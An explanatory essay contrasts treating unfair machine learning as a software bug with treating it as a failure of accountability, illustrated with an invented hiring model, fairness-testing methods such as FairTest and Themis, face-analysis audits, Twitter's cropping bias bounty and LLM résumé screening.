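# Unfair machine learning as a bug to be fixed or as a failure of accountability

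## One unfair system, described in two ways

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a treatment or bail. Machine learning produces a decision rule from records of past cases, whereas in older software a programmer had to write the rule. Some of these systems discriminate unfairly, which means they systematically deny people a good, or burden them, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Two descriptions can fit the same unfair system. An engineer may call the unfairness a bug, a flaw that makes the program behave differently from what its makers required, and try to fix it. Someone else may call it a failure of accountability, and ask who must explain and justify the outcome to people who can judge it and may impose consequences.

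### How people build a learned model

Suppose a firm wants software to sort job applications and has records of people it hired in the past. Each record pairs features (years of experience, degrees, words in the résumé) with a label, the outcome the firm wants to predict, such as a manager's rating after the first year. A training program starts with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. It repeatedly compares the formula's predictions with the labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the total error. The resulting formula is the model. It gives each new applicant a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "accept" or "reject". People chose the records, the label, the measure of error and the cut-off, and each of those choices can change who is accepted, even though no programmer wrote a line that rejects a particular kind of person.

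Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use an imaginary loan-approval system to explain the stages of building and deploying a model. Qualities such as "creditworthy" or "good employee" can't be measured directly, so a team chooses a target it can measure, such as a credit score or a manager's rating. It then decides whose data to collect. Sampling state residents, past loan applicants or people with credit cards would each produce a different dataset. Next, the team fills in missing values and splits the data. In the example, 600 of 1,000 records are used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models, and 300 are held back for the final test. The team also has to choose a measure of success for that test. An applicant worries about being refused a loan she deserves, while the lender worries about funding people who won't repay. Finally, the team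 sets a cut-off and deploys the model, and loan officers use its scores to make decisions, possibly about a population that differs from the one in the data.

Monitoring should continue after release. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a vendor's platform for candidates and draw up shortlists. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so a fairness test from 2017 would have been badly out of date five years later. The gap narrowed even though she found no record that anyone had retrained a model or intervened on purpose.

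### Why the errors can fall unequally

Training reduces the total error, and a large group contributes more to that total than a small one. If a group makes up 5% of the records, a model that is wrong about half of the group loses only 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, stresses that researchers choose to maximise average accuracy, and that this choice tends to favour the majority.

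A shortage of examples is only one possible cause of unfairness, and Suresh and Guttag give two cases that show why the cause matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it performs better for women. Her co-worker's model, which predicts which job candidates are suitable, seldom picks women, and adding more women's records doesn't change this. His labels were human ratings of quality, so if the raters marked women down, more ratings from the same source could only repeat the pattern.

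Unfairness can also come from how a system's components interact. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that hiring systems often combine components from several vendors. A résumé parser, which extracts facts from a document, may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

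Unequal errors are not inevitable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes an audit by Pavlopoulos that ran 30,384 evaluations on paired résumés. Gender and race had almost no effect overall, but had small effects for some combinations of model and context. Other audits in the same review did find differences by name and by disability, so each system has to be tested separately.

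### Friedman and Nissenbaum on bias

A measured difference may or may not be unfair. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum addressed this question in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Abeba Birhane's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places the paper at the point where algorithmic bias was becoming a distinct academic subject. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. The discrimination is unfair if the system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

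Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. They imagine a credit-rating program in which a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant suffers an injustice, but the glitch could have affected anyone, so they call the program error-prone rather than biased. Their opposite case is the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War, whose tracking got worse the longer the system ran because of a timing error. That flaw was systematic and led to deaths, but it isn't bias either because it involved no unfairness between people.

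A system can meet the definition without bad intent. Stinson describes a case from Toronto in 2020, when school boards used an apparently harmless rule and assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards couldn't hire teachers fast enough, so children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late.

Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three kinds by its source:

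- Preexisting bias is already there in society, or in the attitudes of the designers, before the system exists. It can enter without anyone noticing.
- Technical bias comes from technical limits and decisions: a screen too small to show every option, a misused random-number generator, a formula that captures a vague concept badly.
- Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the designers have finished, when users turn out to have different abilities or values from the ones the designers expected. Written instructions for people who cannot read are an example.

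The boundaries between the categories in the 1996 scheme are blurry. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road during car rides, so that a city could decide where to send repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so the app reports more bumps there. Stinson thinks it is hard to say whether this is a preexisting inequality, a technical dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between the expected users and the real ones, and concludes that the scheme is too coarse for some present-day cases.

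The paper ends by proposing that people judge computer systems by their freedom from bias as well as by their reliability, accuracy and efficiency. That would make bias something a competent engineer checks for, much like a bug. But Nissenbaum also published a separate paper in 1996 warning that computers were eroding accountability, so the two ways of talking about unfair software have shared an author from early on.

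### An invented hiring example

In a simple hypothetical example, a software company (the developer) builds a model that screens job applications. An employer (the deployer) uses it on 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In group A 500 people are truly qualified, and in group B 300 are, so the base rates (the share of each group that is qualified) are 50% and 30%. The model sorts the applicants as follows.

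| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, accepted | 450 | 225 |
| Qualified, rejected | 50 | 75 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 50 | 25 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 450 | 675 |
| Precision (share of the accepted who are qualified) | 450/500 = 90% | 225/250 = 90% |
| Miss rate (share of the qualified whom the model rejects) | 50/500 = 10% | 75/300 = 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |

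The model may look even-handed to the employer, because in each group nine in ten of the people it accepts are qualified and it gets 900 of 1,000 applicants right. But a qualified applicant has a one in four chance of being wrongly rejected in B, compared with one in ten in A. The model wrongly rejects 75 qualified people in B, and would reject 30 if it missed them only as often as it does in A.

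The acceptance rates need careful interpretation because even a perfect model would accept more people from A than from B (500 against 300). The actual model accepts 500 people from A, where its mistakes cancel out in the total, and 250 from B, where they lower the total by 50. We also assume that nothing about the job justifies the extra misses in B. Without that assumption, the table would show a disparity but not whether it amounts to unfair discrimination.

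A real employer could not fill in this table from its own files, because it finds out whether someone can do the job only if it hires her. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem, which lenders also have, since they find out whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. An employer that looked only at the people it had accepted would count no missed candidates in either group, so the difference in miss rates would seem to be zero. Acceptance rates can be calculated without knowing who is qualified. Galdón-Clavell had some 497,000 records in Barcelona but no data on candidates' qualifications, so she could compare shortlisting rates but could not compute miss rates. For the example, suppose that an independent assessor has tested all 2,000 applicants and everyone accepts the results.

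### The same result, told twice

One description treats the unfairness as a defect. Under the developer's specification, which sets out what the system must do, the miss rates of the two groups may differ by at most two percentage points, but the measured difference is fifteen. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "fairness bug" for an imperfection that causes this kind of mismatch between the fairness conditions developers require and those that actually hold. The engineers therefore look for the imperfection. The training data may have included too few people from B, the labels may have been managers' past ratings that undervalued them, or the cut-off may be in the wrong place for their scores. The engineers change whatever they find, test again and release a new version. If the miss rate in B falls to 12% while A stays at 10%, the model meets the requirement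 and misses 36 qualified people in B instead of 75.

The description of the system as a failure of accountability starts with the 75 qualified people whom the employer turned away. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists what anyone has to settle in such a case: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The employer might have to answer for rejecting qualified people from B two and a half times as often as qualified people from A. The developer might have to answer for selling the model without comparing miss rates, or for comparing them and not disclosing the difference. They would answer to a forum, meaning the person or body entitled to question them, such as a court, a regulator or the rejected applicants. The forum hears what each of them knew and why they went ahead, and decides whether the reasons are good enough.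 It may accept the explanation, impose a fine or order compensation.

The people in both stories accept the arithmetic but look for what went wrong in different places. An engineer hunting a defect looks for a faulty part of the system, such as a small sample or a bad label, while a regulator who wants an account looks for conduct, such as a decision to release the model without checking it. Stinson treats the location of the bias and responsibility for it as separate questions, and argues that answering one tells you little about the other. A dataset can be the source of the bias even if the people who gathered it took reasonable care, and programmers with good intentions can still produce a biased model.

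The standard also differs. A tester compares the model with its specification. If the developer had required only equal precision, the model would pass, with 90% for each group, and there would be no fairness bug to report. A forum can apply its own standard, drawn from law or professional norms. The employer would then offer equal precision as one reason in its defence, and the forum would decide whether it was sufficient.

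Repairing the model is the job of whoever can change it, usually the developer, though an employer may be able to move the cut-off. The duty to answer for the system can fall on someone who couldn't change its code, such as the corporate officers and government purchasing officials that Cooper and colleagues mention. Engineers can finish a repair without speaking to any applicants, but when someone has to answer to a forum, the applicants may be the ones asking the questions.

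The engineers close the matter when the new version passes the test, and reopen it if monitoring shows the gap coming back. A forum closes the matter after it has heard the explanation, reached a judgement and made sure any penalty is carried out. Either can happen without the other. The developer could ship a repaired model without any of the 75 ever learning why the employer had rejected them, or a court could award all of them damages while the employer went on using the old version.

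## What a software bug is, and what the word can excuse

A bug is a departure from a specification, so nobody can recognise one by studying the program alone. In everyday use, the word covers three things that a 1996 survey by Osterweil, quoted in Shay David's *Opening the sources of accountability*, names separately. An error is a flaw in someone's reasoning. It leads to a fault, a malformed piece of the program. When the program runs, the fault causes a failure, which means the program doesn't do what people required and expected.

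The error can lie a long way from the failure. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, recounts the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. This crashed the standby copy of the software and, almost immediately afterwards, the active copy, which was running the same calculation. Bad data then reached the guidance software, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, causing direct losses of about $370 million. The subroutine's only job was to keep the rocket balanced on the ground. The designers had left it running past lift-off in case of a short delay, and the inquiry board found that nobody had fully understood the decision's possible consequences.

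### Coding errors, design errors and expected errors

Kroll distinguishes two meanings of "correct". A system can be correct because it follows the rules people set for it, or because those rules are the right ones. A coding error breaks the rules, for example by making the program run out of memory or loop forever. With a design error, the program follows its specification, but the specification describes the wrong task or omits something that matters. David takes an example from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. The American early-warning system for ballistic missiles once interpreted radar signals reflected by the rising moon as a Soviet attack, because its designers had not considered the moon.

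People can disagree about which of these errors has occurred. *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) describes how the airline TUI miscalculated the weight of its flights because its software classed every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child. The software counted about 77 pounds for each of these women instead of about 152. The code failed if its specification was to estimate each passenger's weight, but if the specification was to treat "Miss" as a child, the code was fine and the design was wrong.

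Learned models also make statistical errors, which people expect because no predictor is perfect. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, give two reasons why a learned model will always make some. First, it only approximates the true relation between features and outcome, because it infers that relation from a limited set of examples. Second, even the true relation leaves some cases undecided, because unrecorded factors also affect the outcome. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 70 of them are qualified. A rule that uses only the files has to treat all 100 alike. It makes 30 mistakes if it accepts them and 70 if it rejects them, so it makes at least 30. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

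All three errors can occur in the hiring example. Suppose most of the employer's branches recorded managers' ratings with 5 as the best score, but one branch used 1. An engineer merged the files and labelled the whole column "5 = best". That branch's good workers now look like bad ones, and if they came mostly from group B, the model will learn to give group B lower scores. This is a coding error because, under the specification, high numbers mean good performance, and the engineer can correct the column and retrain the model without asking anyone what the system is for.

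Now suppose the column is right, but the managers undervalued people from B. The specification was to predict managers' ratings, and the model predicts them well, so it passes every test of that requirement, but the target itself is the problem. Whether this counts as a bug depends on what "required" means. The model does what the specification required but not what the employer wanted, which was to find people who could do the job. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, cites Cantwell Smith's view that specifications are complicated descriptions and just as prone to bugs as programs. If that view is right, then a design error is a bug in the specification. But showing that a specification is wrong requires a further standard, and people may not agree on that either.

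A wrong rejection can also happen when both the column and the target are sound. The developer can truthfully publish an error rate of 10%, overall and for each group. A qualified applicant from B whom the model rejects is one of the 200 errors the developer said to expect. Her rejection alone breaks no requirement, but the gap between the groups' miss rates is wider than the specification allows, so the pattern of rejections is a fairness bug. At A's miss rate, the model would have accepted 45 of the 75 qualified people it rejected from B, but nobody can say which 45.

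Buda and colleagues instead count any fault in the training data or the training program as a design error of the whole system, which puts the bad column and the bad target in the same category. They also add errors of justification, where a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. Their example is a model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, an error that a tester who counts only wrong answers could miss.

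### Nissenbaum's argument against "bugs"

In 1996, Nissenbaum worried that once people called a failure a bug, they stopped asking who was at fault for it. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, explain her reasoning. She starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. The word "bug" covers mistakes in modelling, design and coding, and people describe all of these as inevitable, even as "natural hazards of any substantial system". Since nobody is at fault for a natural hazard, a failure called a bug no longer looks like the result of a faulty action, and nobody takes responsibility for it. Bugs become, in her words, the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

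A large program will almost certainly contain some faults, but that doesn't mean nobody could have prevented this one. An engineer who had compared the branch's ratings with a few of its written appraisals would have noticed the reversed scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Nissenbaum's explanation that people accept the excuse anyway because there are no clear standards of negligence for software. Without an agreed account of what a careful programmer does, it is hard to separate an innocent bug from a careless one. She advised presuming that someone is responsible for a malfunction until a careful look shows that it was nobody's fault.

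In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged teachers to say "error" instead of "bug", because "bug" suggests a creature that sneaked in while the programmer wasn't looking, when the programmer made the mistake. He also thought the change would lead people to see a program with one error as wrong rather than almost correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Gotterbarn, who holds that "bug" and "computer error" discourage people from seeing mistakes as their own and so make future mistakes harder to prevent.

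In the philosophy of computing, a theory by Floridi and colleagues seems to support Dijkstra. As Manganini describes it, a copy of a program can't malfunction, because whatever goes wrong comes from its design or from the hardware. On this theory, unless the hardware failed, someone made a mistake. De Haas and Houkes object that this makes software engineers responsible for too much, since programs now rely on shared code and outside services that no single team controls. Buda and colleagues accept the worry but doubt that De Haas and Houkes have escaped the problem, because the pair's own analysis of a bug in the game EVE Online ends up blaming the engineers of Windows for not refusing a request to delete files.

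Dijkstra's correction fits the reversed column better than the biased target. An engineer who correctly built a predictor of managers' ratings made no programming error. The mistake was choosing the ratings as the target, and the employer may have made that choice. Anyone who calls this "programmer error" may be blaming the wrong person, which isn't much better than blaming nobody.

### Replies to Nissenbaum

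Peter Szolovits's *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems* (1996), a four-page comment, appeared directly after Nissenbaum's essay in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. In a later reply, David accepts much of her diagnosis and agrees that the industry should adopt an explicit standard of care. But David thinks her other remedy, strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, is unjust for software.

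David's reason is that the word "bug" covers problems that differ greatly in how preventable they are. When everyone knows what the program should do, as with a memory leak, a careful reviewer can usually find the fault by reading the code, and he would hold its makers to a high standard. Laboratory testing is never enough when the world differs from the designers' model of it, because the tests rely on the same model. He puts the moon and the millennium bug in this second group and wouldn't hold the designers accountable in the same way. He suggests that open source code, a self-imposed standard of care and sensible licences would prevent more harm than strict liability.

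The distinction is useful, but David's two groups mix up whether the requirement was clear with whether anyone could have foreseen the trouble. People knew the year 2000 was coming, and they know that managers sometimes underrate a group of workers. The choice of target for the hiring model is a failure of the designers' model of the world, so it would be treated leniently under David's scheme, even though a developer could have asked about the target before writing any code.

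### Accepting a duty or refusing blame

People who treat a failure as a bug may be accepting a duty ("This is our defect and we will fix it") or refusing blame ("All software has defects").

Ananny gives a similar example. In 2021 Twitter apologised for errors in its image-cropping system after an internal audit. The system relied on records of human eye movements, and it rated images of white people as more salient than images of Black people. Twitter could have avoided finding, describing and apologising for the problem by saying that cropping is difficult.

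The other use often begins as an honest warning. Ellen Ullman, a programmer and writer quoted in The Society Pages, said "There is always one more bug" to warn the public not to trust computers too much, because each fix may introduce a new fault. The same words would be a useful disclosure if a vendor said them before a sale. But after the employer has turned away 75 qualified people, the applicants can't learn from those words whether anyone could have prevented the rejections. A better answer would include the requirement that the model broke, who will repair the model, and by when.

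A developer that says "our bug" has accepted the job of repairing the model, but it hasn't yet agreed to let anyone else judge how it came to release it. Ananny warns that if people see an algorithmic error as an odd quirk, the company can debug it privately and on its own timetable. He would rather treat some errors as public problems, especially where people can't avoid the unjust conditions behind them, so that outsiders can ask who benefits from the failure and what a working system would look like.

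Manganini finds both attitudes within research on fair machine learning. Researchers tend to trace unfair predictions to poor design choices, especially about data, which implies that somebody could have chosen better. She argues that this approach has also strengthened the idea that unfairness is an unintended but largely inevitable side effect.

### The moving line between unavoidable and negligent

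Cooper and colleagues observe that as new debugging tools appear and norms change, a bug once considered "inevitable" can come to be seen as sloppy or negligent work, for which programmers can be held accountable. Syntax errors are a simple example. Buda and colleagues note that development software now catches them while a programmer is writing or compiling the code, so there is little excuse for shipping one.

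For a tool to do this, people have to know about it, be able to afford it, and come to expect competent developers to use it. After that, a developer who leaves it out has to defend that choice. David mentions early cars with simple airbags, which look unsafe by modern standards but may have been acceptable when they were built. In the hiring example, a fifteen-point gap in miss rates might pass for bad luck if nobody had a practical way to measure it. Once fairness testing, which looks for such gaps, is cheap and routine, a developer who never compared the groups will find it harder to blame bad luck.

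Cooper and colleagues think that calling an error a bug may often have been just an excuse in 1996, but that the claim is more believable now because wrong classifications are part of how statistical models work. Many machine learning experts would call these errors a feature of the method rather than a bug. Developers distrust a model with 100% accuracy, since it has probably memorised its training data and will do badly on new cases.

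In their example, developers promise that a system for detecting skin cancer will be 94% accurate, and nobody has to answer for its mistakes whether or not it meets that figure. If it does, the developers can say they expected the mistakes. If it does much worse, they can call the drop a bug, when the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients.

A forum can partly check this with arithmetic. At 94% accuracy, 1,000 patients should produce about 60 errors. If the errors are independent, the count will usually fall between about 45 and 75. A clinic that counted 120 could reasonably rule out bad luck, though it would still have to find the cause. But a normal total doesn't rule out a problem, because most of the errors could fall on one group of patients.

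The minimum error also depends on what information the rule uses. In the case of the 100 identical files, 30 mistakes were unavoidable only for a rule that uses nothing but the file. Suppose the employer adds a short work test. Sixty applicants pass, of whom 57 are qualified, and 40 fail, of whom 13 are qualified. Accepting only those who pass gives 3 wrong acceptances and 13 wrong rejections, for a total of 16 mistakes instead of 30. The employer may have good reasons not to pay for the test, but then the 14 mistakes it would have prevented come from a decision about cost.

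Buda and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all classification methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible dataset. The theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere, but it doesn't show that this model had to miss a quarter of the qualified people in B. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* points out that behind any algorithmic decision are people who decided, among other things, that a certain level of error was acceptable. At the software company, for example, somebody looked at 200 errors in 2,000 and approved the release.

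## Treating unfairness as a bug: testing and repair

The practical case for calling unfairness a bug is that software companies already have a routine for bugs. They test for them before release, record them, assign someone to fix them and test again. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) proposed extending this routine to discrimination. It describes algorithmic biases as "new kinds of bugs" and argues that programmers should look for them as rigorously as for security and privacy bugs. One of its examples is the office retailer Staples, which often offered online discounts to customers who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found that people on low incomes paid more because they generally lived further from such shops. The pricing rule didn't use income, so a programmer could have missed the problem when reading the code,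 but comparing the prices that richer and poorer customers paid would have revealed it.

A company that takes this view and would delay a release over a known security hole should also delay one over a known fairness bug. Tramèr and colleagues also see the tests as a step towards accountability, because it is hard to hold a company to account for a disparity that nobody has measured.

### From a requirement to a retest

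Chen and colleagues define fairness testing as any activity that reveals fairness bugs (flaws that break a stated fairness requirement) by running the code. This leaves out reading the program by eye or proving mathematically that it is fair. Applied to the hiring model, the procedure they describe goes like this:

1. **State a requirement.** The developer writes down what counts as fair in a form that a program can check. Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates, while equal opportunity requires equal miss rates. Other requirements concern individuals, for example that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same answer. These requirements can conflict, so the developer has to choose. In the example it chose equal opportunity, with two percentage points of slack.
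2. **Choose a test of whether the model meets it.** Testers call this an oracle. One input is enough to test a tax calculator if the tester knows the right answer. One rejected applicant can't show that miss rates differ, so a fairness oracle has to compare pairs or groups of people.
3. **Generate inputs.** The testers sample real records or invent new ones. Here they use the 2,000 applicants whose ability the independent assessor has checked.
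4. **Run the model and report the fault.** The miss rates come out at 10% and 25%. The report gives the gap, the data and the version of the model, so that another engineer can reproduce the result.
5. **Repair.** The engineers trace the gap to the data, the training program or the cut-off, and change it.
6. **Retest.** They repeat the test, preferably on new applicants, since they may have tuned the repair to the old ones. After release, they keep running it on the people who actually apply.

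A repaired model can pass the retest and still have a large gap, because the test groups are small. Suppose it misses 12% of the 300 qualified people in B and 10% of the 500 in A. The measured gap is two points, but the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the true gap could be more than six. To get the margin down to one point, the developer would need roughly 7,500 qualified people in each group. A large vendor might reach that number by pooling several employers' applicants, but a single employer probably couldn't.

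A gap can also be misleading. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to admit women at a lower rate than men, but individual departments showed either no bias or the reverse. The FairTest program therefore lets developers check whether another factor, such as department, explains a disparity. It also splits users into smaller and smaller subgroups to find where a disparity is greatest. When Tramèr and colleagues used it on a model they had built to predict hospital visits, they found the model was accurate overall, but its errors were concentrated among elderly patients, especially those with certain existing conditions.

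Most testers look only at the model, its training data or the program that trains it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 papers on fairness testing, up to 2023, and found none that tested the parts of a system that don't involve machine learning. If the employer's online form failed for blind applicants, they would never reach the model, so a test of the model would miss the problem. Tramèr and colleagues say their method is for honest developers who want to find problems and isn't designed to catch a company that is hiding them.

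### Themis

The hiring test depends on knowing who was qualified, which real employers usually don't know. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, avoid this problem with Themis, a program that generates an applicant, runs the decision software, changes only a protected attribute such as race, and runs it again. If the decision changes, the software has discriminated on that input, whichever decision was right. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which this happens.

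Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary loan program whose applicants are either green or purple. Suppose the program approves green applicants with a high income and purple applicants with large savings.

| Income | Savings | If green | If purple | Does colour change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Loan | Loan | No |
| High | Small | Loan | Refusal | Yes |
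| Low | Large | Refusal | Loan | Yes |
| Low | Small | Refusal | Refusal | No |

Each colour gets a loan in two cases out of four, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. But the causal score is 50% because colour determines the outcome in two of the four rows.

Real software accepts too many combinations to try them all, so Themis samples at random. If *r* is the number of applicants it has invented so far and *p* is the share whose decision changed, the margin of error is *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*), where *z* depends on how confident the tester wants to be. Themis stops when the margin is small enough. For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, about 660 invented applicants are enough even in the worst case.

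Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of eight systems. Each system had been trained to predict either whether someone earned more than $50,000, using census records, or whether they were a good credit risk, using German bank records. Twelve of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination, and some of those did badly. One was a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions, whose designers had tried to remove discrimination by gender. The rates at which it gave men and women the favourable prediction differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone changed 11.27% of its predictions, and changing race alone changed 38.40%. Galhotra and colleagues didn't have the original code for this system, so they rewrote it, and their version gave results consistent with the published ones. In a different system, whose designers had tried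 to remove discrimination by race, changing race alone changed 0.08% of predictions, but changing gender alone changed 34.50%. Systems with no fairness method typically discriminated less than those with one.

So a retest has to cover more than the attribute the engineers set out to repair. But these percentages are shares of invented people, many of whom may not resemble anybody real. Themis can change an applicant's age without changing their education, although the two are usually correlated. A score of 11% for gender doesn't mean 11% of a bank's actual customers would get a different answer.

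Themis's causal score can also miss discrimination completely. If the hiring model never receives an applicant's group, changing the group can't change the decision, so the score is zero. The miss rates could still be 10% and 25%, because the model may rely on features that differ between the groups. Galhotra and colleagues mention Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery, which didn't use race explicitly but still left out minority neighbourhoods. To find that kind of discrimination, a tester has to compare outcomes for realistic populations. Themis can also do this if the tester supplies the data.

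### Three repairs of the hiring model

Suppose the hiring model doesn't receive the applicant's group, and the engineers have concluded that the labels are sound. They could repair the model in at least three ways.

The engineers could reweight the training data, so that some errors count for more than others. Say the past records include 100 career changers from B with a certificate instead of a degree, of whom 40 turned out to be qualified. A model that treats all 100 alike makes 40 mistakes by rejecting them and 60 by accepting them, so it learns to reject them. If the engineers give each qualified person from B a weight of two, rejecting the group counts as 80 mistakes and accepting it still counts as 60, so the model learns to accept them. The employer then spends time on people like the 60 who weren't qualified. Some reweighting systems go further. The one with the 34.50% gender score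 in the Themis study also flips some of the labels, so by design it trains on records that don't match what happened.

They could add a fairness constraint to training, which then looks for the model with the fewest mistakes among those that meet it. A softer version adds a penalty, so that training minimises the number of mistakes plus λ times the gap in miss rates, where λ is the number of mistakes treated as equivalent to one percentage point of gap. Suppose the original model makes 200 mistakes with a gap of 15 points, and an alternative makes 230 mistakes with a gap of 2. If λ is 3, the original scores 245 and the alternative scores 236, so training picks the alternative. If λ is 2, the original scores 230 and the alternative scores 234, so training picks the original. Somebody therefore has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for each point by which the gap shrinks.

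Counts of mistakes are hard to optimise, so engineers often constrain a smoother quantity instead. One system in the Themis study limits a covariance, which measures how closely two quantities move together. Its designers meant it to prevent gender discrimination, but on the census data, changing only a person's gender still altered 3.80% of its predictions.

Finally, they could keep the model and change the cut-off for one group. Suppose the model accepts scores of 60 and above, and 99 people from B score between 52 and 60, of whom 39 are qualified. If the employer lowers the cut-off for B to 52, it also accepts these 99, and the miss rate in B falls from 25% to 12%. The table compares this with the constrained model, using invented figures for both.

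| | Original model | Constrained training | Lower cut-off for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, rejected in A | 50 (10%) | 60 (12%) | 50 (10%) |
| Qualified, rejected in B | 75 (25%) | 42 (14%) | 36 (12%) |
| Unqualified, accepted in A | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Unqualified, accepted in B | 25 | 68 | 85 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 230 | 221 |

Both repairs reduce the gap to two points. Constrained training does it partly by rejecting ten more qualified people in A, which few people would consider an improvement. The lower cut-off makes fewer mistakes in total, leaves nobody in A worse off than under the original, and needs no retraining. But it requires the employer to know every applicant's group when it decides, whereas for the other two repairs the engineers need that information only for training and testing.

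The lower cut-off also has the most obvious legal problem. The employer would reject someone from A with a score of 55 and accept someone from B with the same score. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated the model's score as a score on such a test, the employer would have broken this rule while trying to comply with another rule against discrimination.

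### Face analysis and image cropping

The best-known evidence that companies can repair unfair models quickly comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could do well on either collection and still fail on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection balanced by gender and skin type. On it, the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

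In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test with results from August 2018. All three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates had fallen too, so in this case the companies didn't have to give up accuracy to reduce the disparity. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the first audit. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos misclassified 22.50%.

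The comparison suggests that publicity accounted for much of the improvement. Amazon could presumably have run the same test on its own product, but the companies that improved were the ones the first audit had publicly named. This wasn't a controlled experiment, though. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier figures, so they might have been improving too, and the three named companies knew which test they had failed and could concentrate on it.

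Companies also pay outsiders to find security bugs, and in 2021 Twitter tried the same with bias. Its own researchers had already spent eight months studying its image-cropping model. Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, called the study "pretty limited in scope" in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), partly because it had simplified race to Black and white. So Twitter released the model and its cropping code and held a contest to find other harms. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the contest opened on 30 July, offered $7,000 in prizes, and had its winners by 8 August.

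The entrants found problems that a comparison of Black and white faces couldn't have revealed. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the graduate student Bogdan Kulynych used beauty filters to show that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another team found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people. Finding this much in nine days for $7,000 supports the idea of treating bias like a security bug. But the contest worked because Twitter handed over the model, and Twitter had already made the main repair. In May 2021 it had stopped using the model for ordinary photos on phones and begun showing them uncropped, having concluded that people are better placed to decide how to crop a picture.

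### Repairing language models that screen résumés

Employers increasingly screen applicants with large language models, which they usually don't train themselves. The easiest repair is to add an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender. When the prompt had little other detail, the instructions almost eliminated the differences in interview rates. Then they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same instructions stopped working, and differences of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%.

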